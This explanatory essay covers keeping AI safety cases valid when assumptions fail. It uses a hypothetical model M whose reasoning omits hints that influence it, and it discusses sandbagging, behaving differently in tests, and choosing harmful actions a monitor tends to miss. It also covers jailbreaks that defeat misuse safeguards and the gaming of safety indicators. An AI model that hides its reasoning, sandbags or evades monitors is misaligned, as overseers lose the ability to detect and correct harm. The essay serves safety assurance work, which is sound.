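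*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 2001) turned this practice into a procedure, based on earlier publications and discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. The engineers found it hard to tell which changes mattered and even harder to trace their indirect effects, partly because many written safety cases did not state the assumptions behind their claims.

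### From a challenge to a repair

The procedure starts when somebody notices a problem in the safety case, which can be difficult when nobody has altered the system. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer in British trains that warns drivers when they pass a signal at danger. The safety case assumes that drivers will act on the warning. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption fails even though the train has not changed. Operators therefore need to routinely collect data on how people use the system as well as how its parts perform.

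The engineer then expresses the problem as a challenge to a requirement, piece of evidence or item of context, such as an assumption. If a component fails more often in service than a fault tree predicted, the engineer marks the challenge with a cross on the fault tree.

The engineer then follows the links from the challenged element. A challenge to a goal, a strategy or a piece of evidence raises doubts about whatever that element supports, whatever lies beneath it and the context around it. A challenge to an assumption spreads further because, in GSN, everything below the goal that carries the assumption inherits it. The engineer therefore has to check that goal and everything beneath it.

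These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They flag the items a change could affect, and the engineer then decides which of them are actually harmed. Kelly and McDermid advise engineers to record their reasons for judging a flagged item unharmed, since one mistaken "no-impact" decision can hide the rest of the damage.

To choose a repair, the engineer asks whether the case would hold with a weaker requirement, a more restricted context or more evidence. Tracing the damaged claims often helps answer this. For example, if a safety claim failed because a reliability claim failed, and the reliability claim failed because one component breaks too often, a better component may restore both claims.

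The engineer starts the repair at the highest damaged claim and works down to the evidence. The repair also changes the system or the argument, so the engineer has to trace its effects in the same way. A new component might fix one branch and invalidate a test in another, so the engineer may have to repeat the tracing and repair several times.

Kelly and McDermid use the example of a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The claim in its safety case is that the computer responds within 5 seconds. Code analysis gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing is 2.4 seconds. After approval, engineers discover a flaw in the analysis tool.

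The test result still supports the claim, with 2.6 seconds to spare. The engineers could accept a weaker argument, postpone the repair, build a different argument or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid favour the rerun because only the tool was at fault. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would restate the lower claim and leave the 5-second claim alone, because the gap between the two figures is a "crumple zone" that absorbs the damage.

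This margin is less reliable than it looks while the analysis is missing, because tests can miss the slowest path through a program and the analysis was meant to rule that out. An engineer who knows the program can judge how likely it is that the tests missed that path, but the diagram doesn't show this.

### Challenges in the GSN standard

Reviewers can challenge a box or a link in GSN using symbols from what SCSC calls the dialectic extension. A challenge is either a piece of evidence or a claim that needs its own argument, and reviewers can challenge the challenge itself. To dispute whether several goals together establish their parent, a reviewer adds a box describing the reasoning and challenges that box.

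Readers who know Pollock's terms may misread SCSC's guidance, which uses "rebut" for a challenge made by an argued claim and "undercut" for a challenge made by evidence. The experiment with planted hints would undercut A2 in SCSC's sense, although it is a rebutting defeater in Pollock's.

According to SCSC, how far a defeat spreads is "a matter for expert judgement", and results may vary. In one of its examples, three goals support a parent. SCSC suggests that they might concern the product, the process used to make it and its record in the field. When new evidence defeats one of the goals, the experts decide that the parent still holds, though less firmly, and that everything that depends on it is weaker too.

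That verdict is sensible for three kinds of evidence about one property, but it goes beyond the original argument. In GSN, the support is indivisible, so the authors had claimed only that the three goals together were enough. Experts who keep the parent are making a new claim, that two are enough. SCSC asks them to record their reasons and suggests doing so in the text that accompanies the diagram. A box in the diagram would be better, since another reviewer could then challenge it. The same reasoning would fail for M's G0, because G1, G2 and G3 cover different dangers and neither G1 nor G3 can replace G2.

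In another example, the experts reject the reasoning that connects a goal to the two goals beneath it, but still treat the upper goal as true. SCSC notes that this goal now lacks support, which the authors must fix in the final version. The gap is harmless in a draft, but in a case that people already rely on, only the experts' belief would support the goal, and the claims above it would show no sign of damage.

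### Limits set before anything changes

Engineers can make some of these judgements in advance. Jaradat and Bate (2017), in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases*, record how far a value may move before anyone has to review the claims that depend on it. A safety contract consists of a guarantee and the conditions under which it holds. For example, it might guarantee that a program finishes a task within 10 milliseconds, provided that engineers use a particular compiler and chip and nothing interrupts the task.

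Jaradat and Bate write their contracts for fault trees, which engineers use to calculate the probability of a serious failure from the probabilities of smaller ones. Each contract gives the highest probability an event can have before the system misses its safety target, under stated assumptions about related events. When a part changes, the engineer compares its new failure probability with the limit in the nearest contract. If it exceeds the limit, the engineer moves up the tree to the first contract with enough margin to absorb the increase. The claims linked to that contract then become suspect, along with their supporting arguments and evidence.

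Their example is an aircraft's wheel brakes, where the probability of the failure at the top of the tree must not exceed 0.000033. Managers want to replace the power supplies in both brake control units. The existing supply has a failure probability of 0.0000675, and all three candidate replacements are less reliable.

| New supply's failure probability | Probability of the top failure | Consequence |
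|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.0000016 | The nearest contracts absorb the change; engineers only update descriptions |
| 0.005 | 0.000028 | A contract higher in the tree absorbs it; engineers review the claims linked to that contract |
| 0.006 | 0.000039 | No contract absorbs it; the brakes need a major redesign |

After accepting a change, the engineers divide up the remaining margin and update the contracts, so every change counts against the same overall limit. Comparing each version of an AI model with the previous one sets no such limit on the total change.

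Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021), in *Safety Case Maintenance*, reviewed 26 methods for keeping safety cases up to date and found that most can flag parts that a change does not harm. An earlier version of Jaradat and Bate's method is one of the exceptions. It avoids flagging unharmed parts by treating every change as a change in the failure rate of a hardware component, so it cannot handle other kinds of problems.

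Suppose M solved 3 of 40 hacking tasks, or 7.5 per cent, and the threshold for concern is 30 per cent. M's company could write a contract for G1 under which the claim stands as long as better elicitation adds less than 22.5 percentage points and the model and tasks stay the same. A new prompting method that added 5 points would need only a note in the file, but one that added 25 would reopen the claim.

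A2 is harder. The company could require M to mention at least 90 per cent of the hints that influence it, but would have no good reason for choosing 90. Nobody has a formula that connects unmentioned hints to harmful actions that the monitor misses, as the formula in a fault tree connects a failing power supply to the loss of the brakes.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for AI systems, also records dependencies but doesn't need such a formula. It labels each piece of evidence with the exact configuration that engineers tested, an expiry date and a list of what the evidence depends on. A change then invalidates evidence "in proportion rather than wholesale". If M's company replaced the monitor, the monitor test would lapse but the capability test would remain valid. Srivastava presents this as an untested specification, and it is only as reliable as the lists of dependencies.

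### Tracing the failure of A2

Suppose the company applies Kelly and McDermid's procedure to the finding that M's reasoning rarely mentions the hints that influence it. The engineer puts a cross on A2, which flags G2 and G3 and the evidence beneath them. The challenge to those goals also flags G0, and since a challenge to a goal raises doubts about what lies beneath it, G1 is flagged too. The rules eventually flag every part of M's case, including parts that Assurance 2.0 would leave alone, but they don't withdraw anything.

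The engineer now has to look at each part. The findings in this table are invented.

| Part | What the engineer finds | Verdict and repair |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Testers ruled out sandbagging by fine-tuning M, without using its written reasoning | Survives; record the reason |
| G2 | The monitor caught 90 of 100 staged harmful actions with M's reasoning and 55 without it | Damaged; change the system |
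| G3 | Auditors relied on M's reasoning for a third of their judgements | Damaged; collect new evidence |
| E4 | Most past incidents came to light through the monitor | Damaged; search the old logs again |
| G0 | It covers all internal work, including work that nobody checks | Damaged; narrow the claim |

The check on G1 fills a gap left by the strict rules, because an engineer has now looked at how the testers worked and found no use of M's reasoning.

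E4 shows a limitation that Kelly and McDermid acknowledge. A goal structure records how evidence supports claims, but not how one piece of evidence depends on another. The incident count came largely from the monitor, yet the diagram has no line from the monitor to the count. The engineer has to know about this dependence, or think to ask, before they can use the diagram to trace the effect.

To repair the case, the company first narrows G0 to work that a staff member checks before anyone uses it. For G2, it changes the system so that M needs a person's approval before acting on live servers, then tests the change. For G3, it repeats the audit and judges M only by its actions.

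These repairs have side effects. If staff receive hundreds of harmless approval requests a day, they may start approving them unread, like the train drivers who cancel the buzzer. The revised case therefore needs a new assumption, that staff read the requests, and some way to check it. The company might instead repair A2 directly by training M to mention hints more often, but that would produce a different model, and E1, E2 and E3 would all describe the old one.

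### A record for each defeater

A later reviewer can check these verdicts only if somebody wrote them down. *Defeater Cards*, published in June 2026 by Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, proposes a standard form for recording them. The researchers surveyed 46 papers, including some on documenting AI models, and derived 16 criteria for recording a defeater. The criteria cover where the doubt came from, who raised it, why it matters, how the team dealt with it and what the two sides argued.

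The card organises this information under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. Five of its fields matter most for tracing:

- **Affected nodes** gives the part of the case that the defeater challenges. The researchers advise starting with the direct target and adding others as the team finds them.
- **Trigger** describes the event or condition that activates the problem, such as a software update, so that a team knows when to look again.
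- **Version** tracks revisions to the defeater itself. One of the criteria also calls for a link to the system version, which a company would have to add for a model that it keeps retraining.
- **Status** shows whether the defeater is open, mitigated or residual.
- **Residual risk** records what remains after the repair.

The researchers filled in cards for two very different systems. The first is a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight and combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. Its safety argument relies on the sensors as backups for one another, but combining them can amplify the error when one is badly calibrated. The drone took evasive action late on two of eight test flights. The card also shows how easily a trace can go wrong, because it labels the affected claim C3.2, while the paper's text places the defeater on a claim labelled G1.2.

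The second system is a molecular program, a set of DNA strands that react differently depending on the order in which inputs arrive. The claim about its timing assumed ideal laboratory conditions. The team adjusted the strands and concentrations, and marked the defeater "mitigated". That status doesn't reflect two remaining problems recorded on the same card: temperature still affects the reactions, and timing errors may build up when circuits are linked.

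The researchers have published 12 more cards, but they leave user studies to future work. The case studies show that the form's designers can fill it in. It is unknown whether another team would trace a failure faster or more accurately with it.

They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records harmless defeaters and omits or misclassifies serious ones to make its case look robust. M's company could impress a reviewer who counts cards by filing forty about typing errors in test reports and none about the monitor. The researchers suggest outside assessment and automatic searches of logs and failure histories, so that at least some of the doubts come from sources the team doesn't control.

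### What the judgement costs

*An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) covers 97 practitioners in 28 countries who had assessed how changes affected safety evidence. They most often did this entirely by hand, and their most frequent complaint was poor tool support. A safety case can contain hundreds of references to other documents, all of which may change. The paper links inadequate change impact analysis to accidents such as the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket.

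The verdicts also depend on which engineer gives them. A second engineer at M's company could reasonably mark G2 "no impact" because the experiment was narrow in scope. Kelly and McDermid don't measure how often two engineers agree, and either engineer may have an interest in keeping the case. Writing down the reason for a verdict helps only if an auditor reads it. "No-impact" decisions deserve an independent check more than the others do, because they end the inquiry into that part of the case.

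Leaving the verdict to engineers means fewer needless withdrawals. Cârlan and colleagues' review found that 17 of the 26 methods can raise false alarms, which somebody has to dismiss before they cause unnecessary work. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) notes that one existing method still relies on manual inspection for this. Repeating tests is also expensive. Jaradat and Bate cite estimates that certification accounts for 25 to 75 per cent of development costs. Unlike a rule, an engineer would also notice that the failure of one assumption in the debate sketch makes the system less useful but no less safe.

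None of this work measures how many withdrawals engineers avoid, or how many of those would have been justified. The case for relying on engineers' judgement is strongest where they know the system well and a mistake would show up quickly, as with a reactor computer they can test again next week. It is weaker for M, because if the verdict on G2 is wrong, the company would miss the incidents that could correct it.

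One compromise is to divide the work between software and engineers according to what is at stake. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) ranks damaged claims by how critical they are and how much new evidence would cost. Software can then renew the evidence for low-impact claims, leaving engineers more time for the serious ones. For M, software would rerun a routine capability test, while people who had no part in approving the monitor would review it.

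Kelly and McDermid's procedure also has no deadline for the verdict and no rule for what M may do in the meantime. It allows engineers to postpone a repair and combine it with later changes, which is reasonable for the reactor while the tests still support the 5-second claim. But M's company could use the same option to leave M's access unchanged for months, with a monitor that catches 55% of staged attacks when it can't rely on M's reasoning.

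## Updates and pauses required by rule

A company can avoid that delay by choosing its response in advance. Before anyone knows whether an assumption will fail, it writes down what it will measure, which value counts as failure, and what will then happen to the model and its safety case. Nobody yet knows which team the rule will hurt, so the people writing it have less reason to make it lenient. A rule is also faster than a review, which matters because M can take thousands of actions while managers are still arranging a meeting.

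Jaradat and Bate's safety contracts are a partial example of a rule that requires updates or pauses. Engineers set limits in advance, but when a value crosses a limit, the contracts only mark some claims as suspect and start a review.

### Indicators that can invalidate a claim

Makers of self-driving vehicles already have rules of this kind. The current edition of the standard UL 4600 (UL, 2023) covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that can operate autonomously, and it requires manufacturers that follow it to use safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator ties a measurement to a claim in the safety case. Engineers compare the measured value with a threshold throughout the product's life, and the result determines whether the claim holds.

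Suppose a car's safety case claims that the cameras lose track of a pedestrian at most once in 10,000 kilometres. The manufacturer counts these losses on real roads, and if they happen more often, the claim is false, however good the original tests were. Total distance driven would not be an indicator, because no claim in the case becomes false when it changes.

Using indicators assumes a different purpose for a safety case than the traditional one. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes traditional cases as static. Engineers use them to become confident enough to approve a system for service, and if they have to change the argument afterwards, it was invalid to begin with. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) had already proposed, with an example from aviation, a life cycle for "dynamic" safety cases in which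 engineers keep checking their design assumptions against what happens in operation, so that they can act before an accident.

### Indicators for M

M's company could attach an indicator to each of its three assumptions. The thresholds and responses here are invented.

| Assumption | What the company measures | Threshold | Claims that lose support | Response fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
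| A1: full ability | Hacking tasks, out of 40, that M solves with any new prompting, tools or training | 12 or more | G1, G0 | Only named staff may use M until testers repeat E1 |
| A2: honest reasoning | Share of influential planted hints that M's reasoning mentions, from 200 a month | Below 90% | G2, G3, G0 | M loses access to live servers within a day |
| A3: same behaviour in tests | M's rate of forbidden shortcuts in real work, minus its rate in tests | Above 1 percentage point | G1, G3, G0 | A person checks all of M's work until auditors repeat E1 and E3 |

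M solved 3 tasks in the original test, so A1, taken literally, is already false if M solves a fourth with a better prompt. The threshold is 12 because G1 fails at that point, and the company has decided that G1 still holds if the error in A1 is smaller.

The indicator for A3 uses M's actions. Searching M's written reasoning for remarks about being tested would be easier, but the check on A3 would then depend on A2. The indicator would improve if M stopped writing down its suspicions, even if it still had them.

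The threshold for A2 is as arbitrary as it was in a safety contract, and the monthly figure can also fall below it by chance. Suppose M really mentions 92 per cent of the hints. With 200 hints a month, the figure will fall below 90 per cent about one month in eight, so the company has roughly an 80 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it waits for two bad months in a row, that chance drops to about 14 per cent, but M keeps its access for an extra month after a real failure. A second threshold solves most of this problem. The company could act at once on a figure below 80 per cent, which would almost never occur by chance, and wait for confirmation of anything between 80 and 90. A model that rarely mentions the hints would then lose its access after the first month.

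### A safety case that recalculates its own risk

An indicator compares one number with one limit. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) instead feed several measurements into a model of the overall risk and base the rule on the result. Their hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant that could help a novice cause a large-scale harm, so the developer cannot use an inability argument and must rely on safeguards. It trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens inputs and outputs, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and patches newly found weaknesses every 24 hours. The safety case's top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a threshold, T.

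To test the safeguards, the developer pays a group of people, called a red team, to try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long they need. A separate team estimates how much time a banned user would lose. The result is a curve showing how much effort each further answer takes.

The risk model then estimates the expected harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage if one succeeds, f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift.

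The safeguards affect p(t) by slowing the work down. If a novice needs r answers and could use Q of them a day, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards, reaching the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting around the safeguards.

Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use two a day, which takes 30 days. The red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards would take another 90 days, and only 5 per cent of novices would persist for all 120. Then someone publishes a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, and the 90 days fall to 10. If 30 per cent of novices would persist for 40 days, and novices almost never succeed without the assistant, the added risk is about six times what it was. The developer can put the new time into the model and compare the result with T, without having to debate how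 serious the jailbreak is.

Three policies connect the estimate to the developer's decisions. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T, keeps the red team working after release, and corrects a dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues say the month is arbitrary but show how to test it. They simulate many deployments in which novices start at different times and a jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass T because novices still need time to finish their attempts, so a one-month deadline is short enough. A month would be far too long for a harm that someone could cause in days, and they leave such harms as an open problem.

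The wording of the trigger matters as much as the month. In one version of the argument, the month begins when the developer sees the risk rising towards T. In another, it begins when the developer finds the risk already above T. Only the first version fits the top claim, because under the second the assistant could spend weeks over the limit while the developer followed its policy exactly.

The model's result changes only when somebody changes its inputs. A faster jailbreak changes E(r), but the result would stay the same if the harmful requests in the test turned out to be unlike those real attackers make. The case also assumes that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in use, which is M's A3 again. Part of the evidence for this is a judgement that the language models of early 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have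 to make that judgement again for each new model.

The weakest evidence in the case is for the claim that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month. That evidence is the developer's policy of doing so, which shows what the company intends. Records of past corrections or drills would be better evidence that it will act, and Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release. They describe the risk calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think it is still generally more helpful than having none.

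### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI proposed rules for its own work in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, around the time it paused training of its latest model. OpenAI argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its performance on tasks. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

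*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After the training team finishes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

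Letting any one reviewer veto a run stops both flawed and sound runs more often than a majority vote would. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50 per cent chance of noticing a fatal flaw and a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a sound case. If they judge independently, at least one of them stops a flawed run 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a majority. They also stop a sound run 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent. Reviewers who read the same documents and work for the same company are unlikely to be independent, so the real advantage is probably smaller. The dissent report may help, since the training team did not write it.

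Two further rules apply once a run has started. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security vulnerability, the company must start a prepared plan for pausing every related run. The second rule resembles Assurance 2.0, in which an unresolved doubt is enough to withdraw a claim, but the rule also requires the company to pause training.

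Another guideline covers what a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, has already done. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), developers should be able to identify every downstream use of the model's output, for instance as training data or as grades for another model's answers, and remove the effects if necessary. These effects spread through data, so a diagram of the argument would not show them. If M graded exercises for its successor before A2 failed, M's company would have to check the successor's training records. OpenAI's guidelines therefore also call for tamper-proof records of what models do in training, evaluation and internal use.

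Both Chinese reports say that OpenAI was already implementing these recommendations and expected to keep changing them. Some automatic stops were in place by November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Measure | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent report and individual vetoes | A safety case goes to review | Recommended; OpenAI was introducing it in September |
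| Automatic pause of a run | Nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | Recommended; OpenAI was introducing it in September |
| Plan for pausing all related runs | A new problem could invalidate the safety case | Recommended; OpenAI was introducing it in September |
| Tracing a misaligned model's downstream uses | Developers need to remove its influence | Recommended; OpenAI was introducing it in September |
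| Automatic stop of a training task | Monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet | In place by November |
| Stopping a research model's output within 35 seconds | Someone gives the order | In place by November |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation | None | Long-term aim |

The 35 seconds start with the order to stop, which is probably the last and shortest part of the delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Someone then has to read the alert and decide. A faster switch would make little difference unless alerts also came sooner or the stop needed no human decision, as when a model reaches the internet.

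### What the law adds

A company can't change the law the way it can change its own guidelines. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers model reporting, incident response and updates to the framework itself.

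The EU code contains the legal trigger closest to a defeater. A developer's model report explains why the developer considers a model's risks acceptable. The developer has to update the report when something undermines that justification, even if no one has been harmed. If M were on sale in Europe and its report relied on the monitor, the experiment with planted hints would be a strong reason to update the report.

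SB 53 relies more on company frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. Incident reports are better suited to a break-in than to the failure of A2, which researchers found in an experiment without seeing M do anything harmful. For a finding like that, much depends on what the company promised in its framework. California must decide how detailed these frameworks should be as it implements the law.

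M is also an internal tool, so the rules may only partly apply to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and, in some cases, internal models when the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. That would include a model that evades its monitor, but not necessarily one whose hacking ability the company has underestimated.

A duty to update a document does not by itself require a change in how people use the model. M's company could add an accurate account of A2's failure to its report and still let M keep its access to live servers. A rule has to link the two, either in law or in the company's own framework, such as the rule that M loses its access when the share of mentioned hints drops below 90 per cent.

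### Failures that nobody foresaw

People can set thresholds only for failures they have thought of. If A2 were missing from M's case, nobody would be planting hints, and the other indicators would look normal.

When companies test new safeguards against old failures, the tests leave out any kind of failure that nobody has noticed. OpenAI built a monitor that follows a model's whole course of action on long tasks and can pause the session. To evaluate it, the company replayed situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence, but only about the kinds of misbehaviour that were replayed.

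One reply is to put indicators on the higher claims as well. For G2, M's company could have people read a random sample of M's logs each week and count the harmful actions that the monitor missed. A rise in that number would count against G2 whichever assumption had failed, including one missing from the safety case. But the company would learn of the failure only after M had done some harm, and if serious harm is rare, a small sample may contain none for a long time.

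Under OpenAI's pause plan, any new problem that could invalidate the safety case triggers a pause, whether or not anyone anticipated it. Someone still has to judge whether a particular finding meets that description, but this question is narrower than the one Kelly and McDermid's engineers face. The engineers have to decide how much of the argument survives and what to do about it, while under the pause plan one person has to decide only whether the doubt is serious enough to stop work.

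### Thresholds that people game or relax

When a model's continued operation depends on a number, people have a reason to improve the number. M's company could train M on planted hints until it mentioned 95 per cent of them. This would improve the indicator, but M might have learned to mention only that kind of hint. Similarly, if a run pauses when nobody acknowledges an alert, an employee can keep it going by clicking "acknowledge" without investigating.

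The usual remedy is to have outsiders do some of the measuring. M's company could ask an outside group to write new hints every month and keep them secret from the people who train M. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such assessors can make gaming harder, provided the company doesn't choose what they look at.

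A company can also change the threshold openly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment, and that developers may update the policies as they learn more. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall to see the update but complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this came after OpenAI's model Astra had neared a critical threshold for cyber risk.

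A company can have good reasons to change its limits as a model approaches them, though it may look as if it is making room for the model. Most of the old document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). People who write thresholds years ahead will get some of them wrong, and the errors often become clear only when a model gets close.

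A rule can allow for corrections without becoming worthless. The company could let anyone tighten a threshold immediately, but apply a looser one only to models it hasn't yet tested. It could also require the people who want the change to publish their reasons, and give the decision to someone with no stake in the release. M's company could then still correct a badly chosen figure of 90 per cent, but the new figure wouldn't apply to M, which has already been tested and scored 88.

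### The cost of stopping

Rules that stop work automatically will sometimes stop it unnecessarily. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that customers will face longer release cycles because OpenAI paused training. Pauses can also disrupt safety research. Help Net Security reports that after the August pauses, OpenAI prioritised moving its safety and alignment work into secured environments, while a significant number of other workloads remained on hold. Monitoring for the triggers also takes extra computation, which Constantin puts at about 20 per cent for OpenAI's new monitoring.

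Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. In the earlier example, M's company expected about 1.1 harmful incidents a year, or roughly 0.02 a week, once its confidence in G0 had dropped to 0.47. Stopping M for a week is worthwhile only if an incident would do more harm than losing about 47 weeks of M's work. An attack on a power grid would certainly be worse than that, but a leak of customer records might not be for a company that depends heavily on M.

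False alarms also do harm that is harder to see. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf". An employee who knows that reporting a doubt will stop a colleague's project may wait until the evidence is overwhelming. The company would then learn of defeaters later than it would without the rule.

Smaller stops reduce all these drawbacks. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks can pause a single session and ask the user to check it. If the alarm was false, the user can let the model continue, which delays the work by only a few minutes, though the user making that decision also wants the work finished. Under M's rule for A2, M loses access to live servers but can still write drafts. A full halt makes sense when a failure affects everything M does, or when nobody yet knows how far it extends.

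The company also needs a rule for restarting after a pause. Otherwise M will probably get its access back when a deadline approaches, whether or not anyone has repaired the argument. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run needs a reviewed safety case to continue as well as to start, so each senior reviewer should be able to veto a restart. For M, the condition could be that somebody repeats the monitor test without M's written reasoning and the catch rate meets a threshold the company set before the test.

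## Whether the written argument shows what really depends on what

The engineer who traced the failure of A2 had to know that M's low incident count (E4) was mostly due to the monitor, because no line in the written case connects E4 to the monitor. Someone who followed only the lines could not find out that G3 loses some of its evidence when the monitor proves unreliable.

All four responses to a failed assumption share this weakness, because each starts from the dependencies that somebody has written down.

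### How a missing link can reverse the evidence

If the company learns of incidents only through the monitor, the expected count is N × c, where N is the number of harmful actions M takes and c is the share the monitor catches. A low count can mean that M takes few harmful actions or that the monitor misses most of M's harmful actions. The count falls as the monitor gets worse, so a failing monitor makes G3 look better supported.

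Suppose a well-disposed M would accidentally take 2 harmful actions in six months, an ill-disposed M would take 40, and the company has recorded 2 incidents. The table uses these invented figures to compare three catch rates, assuming incidents occur at random.

| Share caught | Expected count if M is well disposed | Expected count if M is ill disposed | What a count of 2 suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
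| 90% | 1.8 | 36 | M is almost certainly well disposed |
| 55% | 1.1 | 22 | M is almost certainly well disposed |
| 5% | 0.1 | 2 | The count is about 60 times likelier if M is ill disposed |

If the monitor's detection rate is 55 per cent, as it was without M's reasoning, the missing link hardly matters. But a model that wanted to avoid detection would choose actions that the monitor tends to miss, so the true rate could be far lower. If it were 5 per cent, the count that the company cited in support of G3 would be strong evidence against G3.

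M's case could contain other undrawn links. If M helps write the software that tests the monitor, E2 depends on G3, because an ill-disposed M could make the test too easy. If the same two people designed the capability test and the alignment audit, one misconception could undermine both. An analyst can calculate the effect of a shared assumption only if it appears in the diagram.

### Authors who look for support

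*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), as probably the best-known critic of using safety cases in regulation. It lists confirmation bias first among her objections.

This bias affects the links as well as the evidence. An author who needs support for G3 finds a low incident count and adds it to the case. Because the count supports G3, the author has little reason to ask who or what produced it.

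Safety engineers mostly accept that confirmation bias is a real problem in safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), regard the risk as credible, although they reject some other objections to safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, citing research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without confirmation bias.

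Leveson and Wilkinson disagree about whether outside scrutiny corrects the bias. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson draws on a decade of regulating North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha and replies that British and Australian offshore regulators put so much weight on challenging the document because of this bias. A regulator who only reads the document would still miss a dependency it leaves out. An offshore inspector has a better chance of finding one, because they can also visit the platform and compare it with the case. The equivalent for M would be an outsider with access to the logs, the test software and the people who ran the tests.

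Another reply, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 post on a system safety mailing list, questions whether assessors are biased. Its writer knows companies that submit the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation certifiers and to safety case assessors, and sees no difference in how the two groups work. This is one experienced person's impression, and it concerns the assessors, not the case authors who choose which links to draw.

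Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), consider the charge of confirmation bias long answered, because engineers now use defeaters to argue against their own claims. Defeaters help when somebody thinks of the right doubt. But even after a reviewer has done the hard part and attached a defeater to A2, nobody will trace it to E4 without also knowing where the incident count came from.

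Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and says that published North Sea figures do not support it. He cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules improved how hazards were identified and controlled. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing the case. The review covered perceived benefits, so it is some evidence that writing a case uncovers hazards, but it does not show how many a typical case still misses.

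### Failures in real safety cases

Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) is the most detailed public account of a safety case that failed. The aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger of fuel leaking onto a hot pipe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes Haddon-Cave as writing that the case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

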